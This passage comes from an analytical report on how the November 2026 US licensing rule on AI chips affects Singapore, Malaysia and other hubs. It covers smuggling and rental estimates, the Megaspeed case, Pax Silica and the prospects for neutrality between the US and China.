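| Epoch AI | Compute smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The agreement between the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based its second method on CNAS's work. CNAS (2025) attributes some of the uncertainty to a lack of resources at BIS, whose enforcement budget has fallen in real terms while its responsibilities have grown.

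Trade records also hint at chip smuggling from Malaysia to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI says the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The difference doesn't prove smuggling, because countries often record the same trade differently. For example, China may list a server as Malaysian when Malaysia recorded it as an export to Hong Kong.

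### How much do Chinese companies rent?

The Institute for Progress forecast that rented computing would supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and about a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The 2027 figure is now a rough estimate of what Chinese companies could lose if BIS refused every licence.

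ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the chips China made, bought legally, smuggled and used remotely total 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A quarter of that total would be about 700,000, with a range of 450,000 to 1.2 million. This is only a rough guide to the scale of renting, because that share and the total come from different researchers and may not describe the same date.

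On those figures, Chinese companies rent about as much computing power as smugglers have delivered to date. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents would be about 24% of ChinaTalk's total for China. Epoch AI puts the share at about a third, at least partly because it leaves rented chips out of China's total.

There is plenty of computing to rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. It subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services, then the chips set aside for leading American AI developers, which leaves about 9 million for everyone else. The estimated 700,000 that Chinese customers rent would be about 8% of those, spread across many countries.

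None of these estimates shows how much compute Chinese companies rent in Singapore or Malaysia. Lawrence Wong says his government knows how data centres in Singapore use their advanced chips, so it could probably produce a much better figure than outside researchers. Johor matters more than Singapore because it has far more new capacity and much of the evidence about Chinese customers comes from Malaysia.

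### Megaspeed

Singapore-based Megaspeed International rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia. It was founded in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company and became South-east Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. The company and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, though some reports put its purchases at more than $4.8 billion.

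US officials began investigating in 2024 because they suspected that Megaspeed was helping Chinese buyers get restricted chips. Raj, in *Explained*, and HeadTopics describe what followed:

- **February 2025:** Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about server purchases.
- **May 2025:** The US Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed.
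- **June 2025:** Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The same month, Singapore helped the United States check chips at Megaspeed in person.
- **16 November 2026:** The US Justice and Commerce departments confirmed their investigation in a joint statement.
- **23 November 2026:** BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, citing a risk that they would divert advanced chips.

The joint statement promised to apply the full extent of the law to any crimes "that may have occurred", according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. BIS needs only a finding of risk to put a company on the Entity List, and the Justice Department had not charged Megaspeed when BIS listed it, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in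 the Huang scandal*.

The main public evidence of diversion is that Nvidia found fewer of its processors at Megaspeed's sites than trade records showed the company had imported. The records showed imports of at least 136,000, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000, according to a news investigation that Epoch AI quotes. The other 50,000 would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, or a sixth of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

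The missing chips could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China. The investigators may already have the serial numbers and delivery records that could show where the chips went.

Megaspeed also rented much of its computing to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. This differs from diversion because Alibaba could use the chips without moving them to China. Whether the rentals were legal might depend on BIS's disputed claim about main remote users. BIS also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba unit in Singapore. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

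The case shows data centres elsewhere in the region how slow enforcement can be. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS listed it, and BIS had added no new companies to the list since October 2025. Under the November rule, a purchase by a company like Megaspeed would need approval before the chips were shipped, which should at least prompt questions about where it planned to install them.

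### Who gains and who loses computing power

The rule should affect who gets AI chips more than how many exist. Nvidia can sell every accelerator its suppliers can make, so a server that does not go to a Malaysian company will probably go to someone else. American cloud companies are the most likely to benefit. They can still import chips into all five countries without a licence and may find it easier to get land and power in Johor if local rivals can't fill their buildings.

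Local operators with Chinese customers have the most to lose. They need one licence to receive new chips and another to rent large amounts of computing to those customers. NextShark reported that shares in two Malaysian data-centre builders fell by nearly 20% the day after BIS announced the rule. It also cited an analyst who said an earlier US chip rule had delayed new project awards by six or seven months.

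Even operators that eventually get a licence may lose money while they wait. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that lenders hesitate to lend if a company can't say when its chips will arrive. He expects companies with Chinese links to face months of delay on new projects. An American competitor could have a similar data centre running by then.

Local companies that only rent computing power should lose much less than those that want to own chips, because American cloud providers can still serve them. They may even have more capacity to choose from if data-centre operators have to replace their Chinese customers.

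The Emirates has an advantage over South-east Asia because G42 can receive chips without a licence, while a Singaporean company has to apply for each purchase. Investors who want to build a large data centre outside the United States therefore have a reason to prefer Abu Dhabi, although data centres in both places face limits on renting to Chinese companies. The advantage will shrink if G42's approval lapses in April.

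Chinese developers will probably lose some of their rented computing, but how much depends on decisions BIS has yet to make. If BIS refused every application, and the Institute for Progress's estimate for the end of 2026 is right, they could lose close to a quarter of their AI compute. The actual loss should be smaller, because they can still rent up to the threshold and use exempt systems that recommend products. They can also buy more Chinese chips, or H200s if Nvidia resumes sales. Some tried to secure overseas capacity in anticipation of the rule, according to The Tech Portal, but the February deadline also applies to existing arrangements.

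The first useful evidence should come after that deadline. If data centres in Johor replace their Chinese customers with American ones, the rule will have moved computing away from China at little cost to Malaysia. If BIS grants most of the licences, Chinese companies may keep much of the computing they rent now, and the main change will be that the US government knows about it. The outcome could also depend heavily on whether operators apply for licences at all, since BIS has few ways to find out how a foreign data centre is used if its operator doesn't report it.

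## Whether a country can keep the trust of both governments

On 15 November 2026, Singapore joined the United States and eight other countries in declaring the protection of AI supply chains a "shared endeavor". The next day, the US Commerce Department named Singapore among five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of chips reaching China, and said suppliers would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore.

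Prime Minister Lawrence Wong responded by offering to help US officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said Washington wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* in The Straits Times. He promised that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access to American technology. But the Commerce Department decides on licences, and Helberg's promise does not bind it.

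Singapore has also complained about American cooperation. It had been investigating the cloud company Megaspeed for about four months before it learned that US export officials were interested too. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said investigators then got very little information from the American server maker Supermicro, which they believe was involved in the transactions. Singapore can open its own data centres to inspectors, but it needs American help to get records from an American company. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and FBI did little to help despite repeated requests.

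### What Pax Silica members promise

The November declaration came from Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Singapore was one of seven countries that signed the group's founding declaration in December 2025, along with the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). They include India, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, the Philippines, Germany and the Netherlands.

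The founding declaration is non-binding, as The Straits Times' *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* points out. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, and that they understand the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies on sensitive technology. The declaration contains no commitment to supply a set number of chips or to exempt anyone from export licences.

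The second document, the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, goes a little further by defining the technologies and infrastructure that members should protect, including ports and digital platforms, and proposing five working groups. It imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The declaration never mentions China, but its text, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), describes the signatories as "aligned partners", which is awkward for a government that says it doesn't take sides.

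The group's practical projects include Pax Pass, which would speed up customs checks for members that ship AI equipment through Panama, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). But CEPA's *Pax Silica* criticises the group's unclear membership criteria and vague commitments. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* acknowledges similar complaints but defends the group.

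Critics in Singapore worry more about the purpose of Pax Silica. An article by the activist group Workers Make Possible, republished by Links as *Pax Silica*, calls the initiative an American effort to hold back a technological rival. It also quotes Helberg's denial that the initiative is meant to "ringfence" a supply chain against China.

Membership in Pax Silica seems to have had little effect on access to chips so far. Israel and Singapore are both founders, yet the November export rule made it harder for Israeli designers to order advanced chips and put Singapore on the licence list. India's chip designers can qualify for easier treatment, but India has been in the relevant group of favoured countries since 2018, long before Pax Silica existed. Membership might still help with individual licences, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers how closely a government cooperates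 on enforcement.

### Malaysia accepts conditions on American chips

Malaysia has not joined Pax Silica, but it began tightening its own controls before the November rule. In March 2025 its trade minister said Washington had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and ensure that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship", according to Fortune. Four months later Malaysia introduced its permit requirement for exports of American AI chips. Officials can use the requirement to stop servers from leaving the country, but it does not prevent customers in Shanghai from using servers in Johor remotely.

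Unlike Singapore, Malaysia doesn't seem to closely track the chips it hosts. Its trade minister, Johari Ghani, has asked Washington for a list of local companies and data-centre operators that import restricted Nvidia chips, according to Lowyat.NET's *Anwar*. Malaysia could use the list to monitor the chips more closely, and the government will find it hard to persuade BIS that its checks work without it.

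Johari's main reason for cooperating is trade. Malaysia exported RM233 billion of goods to the United States in 2025 and passed that figure in the first nine months of 2026. He fears a dispute over chips could put those exports at risk.

The United States and Malaysia tried to settle their wider trade relationship in an agreement signed on 26 October 2025. The United States cut its tariff on most Malaysian goods from 24% to 19% and removed it from 1,711 types of product. Those products were worth about $5.2 billion, or 12% of Malaysia's exports to the United States in 2024, according to The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026).

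In return, Malaysia made security promises that could affect its neutrality. The US Trade Representative's summary, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, describes them as cooperation on export controls and investment security. The Malaysian blogger Hector (2025) quotes stronger wording, under which Malaysia would "align with all unilateral export controls in force" in the United States. He also quotes a clause requiring Malaysia to match some American trade restrictions on other countries.

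Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) put this concern first in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). The ministry maintains that the agreement fully protects Malaysia's sovereignty and freedom to set policy, according to The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025). The clause on matching restrictions refers to shared security concerns, so Malaysia could argue that it doesn't share a particular one. A promise to align with all US export controls would make that much harder to argue.

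The agreement's legal status is unclear:

- **February 2026:** The US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs on which the deal was based. Washington replaced them with a temporary 10% tariff on all countries, so Malaysia no longer got a better rate for its concessions.
- **March:** Johari called the agreement "null and void", according to Malay Mail's *Johari* (2026). Later reports said Malaysia had received no formal notice from Washington and was waiting for its next move.
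- **July:** Johari said the government would consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify the agreement (The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026).
- **December:** He cited the agreement's 19% ceiling in arguing against new US tariffs that could bring the total to 28%, as Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026) reports.

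Malaysia is therefore relying on the agreement's tariff ceiling, which helps it, although its own promises on export controls are probably not yet binding. Washington could fairly reply that Malaysia can't have the ceiling without the rest of the agreement.

The threatened tariffs could put more pressure on Malaysian factories than the chip rules do. Ten percentage points are for alleged failures to deal with forced labour, and another 18 would be for excess production capacity. Johari says Malaysia has no excess capacity, and that Washington is counting materials that Malaysian factories import from countries that do. In October he said Malaysia would ask which countries those were and drop them from its list, according to Malaysiakini's *‘Eksport semikonduktor Malaysia ke AS bebas tarif, kedudukan negara kekal selamat’* (2026). If China is one of them, Malaysian manufacturers could have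 to choose between Chinese suppliers and American customers. Chips were still exempt from the tariffs at the time.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia accepts US conditions on American companies' chips but won't apply the same limits to investors from China or elsewhere (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). Chinese companies may still make chips in Malaysia for their own market. Wong Siew Hai, president of Malaysia's chip industry association, said this position showed willingness to comply while protecting the country's autonomy. He also wants Washington to specify which chips it considers critical (The Star, *‘Malaysia must stay neutral on chips issue’*, 2026).

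Anwar can keep both promises when the project is a factory that makes mature chips, because the November rule doesn't stop Chinese companies from investing in one. Keeping both is harder with data centres. Malaysia says it won't block Chinese data-centre projects, but BIS will usually refuse to let a Chinese-owned operator import advanced American chips. The operator could build the data centre but then have to fill it with Huawei's chips, if it could get them.

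### India, the Emirates and Vietnam

Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports that **India** joined Pax Silica on 20 February 2026. India also signed the November declaration and is paying for its own chip industry, with help from American and Taiwanese companies. Membership could bring more cooperation on chipmaking, but The Free Press Journal's *India Enters 10-Nation AI Security Alliance Led By US* (2026) found no specific investment commitments or timetable. India had less to give up by joining than Singapore did, because it already restricted Chinese investment for its own reasons.

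**The United Arab Emirates** has negotiated the best access to chips, and its companies have made large concessions to get it. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the AI company G42 in 2024, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment. The Emirates later promised to invest in the United States, and its approved buyers can now import advanced chips without a licence. The country has also kept close ties with China, and in 2024 it joined BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China.

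**Vietnam** has made fewer commitments on chips. In 2023 it raised its relations with the United States to the same formal level as those with China. In 2024 it agreed to host an Nvidia research centre, and the following year its state-owned telecoms companies bought 5G equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Vietnam was among the countries that accepted US tariffs of 15–20% and offered concessions in return, according to The New Indian Express' *Malaysia exits US reciprocal trade deal after Supreme Court ruling*. It has kept more freedom to deal with both governments than the Emirates, but it also has far fewer AI chips for them to argue over.

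| Country | What it or its companies gave Washington | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Founding membership of Pax Silica, help with inspections | Praise and talks on "trusted access", but still on the licence list |
| Malaysia | Export permits for American AI chips, promises on export controls | A tariff ceiling of uncertain legal force, but still on the licence list |
| India | Pax Silica membership | No new licence requirement, but its favoured status is older |
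| United Arab Emirates | G42's break with Chinese suppliers, investment in the United States | Licence-free chips for approved buyers |
| Vietnam | Trade concessions | Lower tariffs, until the Supreme Court ruling ended the advantage |

The comparison suggests that specific commitments by companies matter more than diplomatic statements. But the Emirates also has enormous wealth and a military partnership with the United States, so Singapore might not get the same terms for the same concessions.

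### How China has retaliated against other countries

Companies that comply with US rules also have to consider how Beijing might react. Okun and Viterale cite three countries whose companies suffered after their governments angered China.

| Country | Trigger | Main measures | An indication of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Agreed in 2016 to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system | Halted group tours and closed most of the Korean retailer Lotte's supermarkets in China | Chinese visitors fell from about 8 million in 2016 to 4 million in 2017 |
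| Australia | Called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in April 2020 | Tariffs on wine and barley, and unofficial limits on coal and other goods | Wine exports to China fell from more than A$1 billion a year to almost nothing |
| Japan | Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested in November 2025 that Japan might respond militarily to an attack on Taiwan | Warned Chinese tourists to stay away, stopped seafood imports and later limited exports with military uses | Chinese visitors in December 2025 were about 45% fewer than a year earlier |

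When China punished South Korea and Australia, it mostly restricted goods and services it could do without, and it kept buying South Korean memory chips and Australian iron ore. If it wanted to punish Singapore, it would probably hurt itself more by refusing Singapore's chipmaking tools than by discouraging its tourists from visiting.

All three disputes also began with a government's public position on security or on China's conduct. A data centre that turns away a Chinese customer to obey a US rule is a much less visible provocation. China has laws it could use against a company that does this, but using them could also hurt Chinese businesses in the region.

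In November 2016, customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from a military exercise in Taiwan and held them for two months. China objected to Singapore's military ties with Taiwan, and relations were already tense over the South China Sea. The dispute wasn't about chips, but it shows that calling itself neutral doesn't always protect a country from Chinese pressure.

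There is no public case of China punishing Singapore or Malaysia for complying with US chip rules. Anwar says China has never objected to Malaysia's technology arrangements with American companies, according to The Rakyat Post's *Anwar* (2026). That account is a little too simple, because in November 2025 China's commerce ministry told Malaysia it had serious concerns about parts of the trade agreement with Washington, though China announced no penalty afterward.

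This record is only partly reassuring, because the November rule is less than three weeks old and China could delay a rare earth licence without giving a political reason. The visible harm so far has come from the US, which put both countries on its licence list even though they were cooperating.

### Which kind of neutrality has narrowed

A country can be neutral in its diplomacy, in which customers its factories serve, and in who may use its AI compute. Whether neutrality is still possible depends on the area, because the scope for it has changed by very different amounts in each.

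Neutral countries can still conduct diplomacy fairly freely with both governments. Malaysia and six other members of ASEAN, the South-east Asian bloc, have joined the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Malaysia is also working with the United States on a government AI cloud. Its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told the South China Morning Post that he was open to joining the US-led Pax Silica initiative and didn't expect China to object. He said he found Beijing easier to deal with than Washington, but that Malaysia leaned towards neither (The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties*, 2026).

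Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, calls this approach "active neutrality". He defends it on economic grounds, arguing that Malaysia trades with everyone and "can't afford to be seen as leaning towards anybody" (Malay Mail, *Amid Middle East tensions, Malaysia rules out unilateral action*, 2026). Singapore has moved somewhat closer to Washington by signing a declaration among "aligned partners", though it has not agreed to exclude China from anything.

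The range of **factory customers** has narrowed moderately. Fabs in both countries can still sell most mature chips to ordinary Chinese companies, and China's purchases of chipmaking tools from both rose in 2025. The limits mainly affect customers that Washington has blacklisted and designers who want advanced chips. They could become much tighter if the US reinstates its rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies or Congress passes the Match Act, which would restrict more sales of chipmaking tools.

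Neutral countries' room to deal with both sides has narrowed most in AI compute. The Straits Times notes that until November, data centres in South-east Asia could generally rent American chips to companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The data centres now need a licence to do so on more than a modest scale.

American companies are exempt from the new shipping licences, so "two companies in the same building in Singapore could face quite different rules", says Ramkishen Rajan of the National University of Singapore in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. The US government decides which of them needs a licence to receive chips, so the market can be unequal even if the host government treats both companies equally.

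The rule has most affected operators that built their business on serving both China and the US, which have lost much of what made them neutral. Operators that never served China have lost little. Singtel, Singapore's largest telecoms company, rents out Nvidia chips mostly to public agencies and researchers in Singapore. It expects the rule to have minimal impact, and has already installed 4 of the 6 megawatts it plans for the service. Even Digital Realty, an American operator, will have to be more careful about which customers it accepts at a new data centre in Singapore.

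### Does a hub have to choose?

Greg Poling of CSIS told Okun and Viterale that compliance would get "progressively harder and harder until you are forced to make a decision". A country might never announce a choice, but its companies could make one for it. If checking Chinese customers costs more than they pay, data centres will drop them, and banks and suppliers that don't want the risk may do the same. Singapore's experience supports Poling's view, because neither joining Pax Silica nor helping with inspections kept it off the licence list.

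The case against Poling is that a country can work with both sides even though individual companies have to choose one. Malaysia could host one data centre with Nvidia chips and American customers, another with Huawei chips and Chinese customers, and a fab that sells mature chips to both. Washington and Beijing both benefit from such arrangements, and Malaysia has something to bargain with. Anwar has said that Malaysia will charge foreign investors who want its help protecting their supply chains. Washington also offered to support Malaysia's AI cloud while Malaysia was considering Huawei for it.

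Poling is mostly right about data centres whose operators want Nvidia's newest chips. The evidence doesn't yet support extending his argument to whole countries or to mature-chip factories. If Malaysia had separate American and Chinese data centres, it would still be neutral in some sense, but the Chinese ones would have much less computing power as long as Huawei had few chips to spare.

Several events in 2027 should show which view is closer to the truth.

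| Event | Would support "hubs must choose" | Would support "hubs can serve both" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January: the suspensions of the US rule on subsidiaries and of China's rare-earth controls expire | Both return, and fabs lose Chinese customers or materials | Both governments extend the suspensions |
| About 17 February: data centres already serving Chinese companies need licences | BIS refuses nearly all of them | BIS approves operators that pass its checks |
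| 6 April: US approval for G42 and its subsidiary Core42 expires | Washington demands a further break with China | Washington renews it on similar terms |
| No fixed date: Malaysia picks suppliers for its AI cloud | The losing side's government penalises Malaysia | Malaysia uses either side's chips, or both, without a penalty |
| No fixed date: Washington reconsiders Singapore's place on the licence list | Singapore stays on it whatever its inspections find | Singaporean companies earn an exemption by passing inspections |

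The January and February deadlines affect different parts of the hubs' business. If BIS refuses the data-centre licences but both governments extend their suspensions, hubs will lose most of their neutrality in AI compute but keep it in their factories. If the rule on subsidiaries also returns, even a fab in Penang with no AI business might have to turn away Chinese customers it can serve today.
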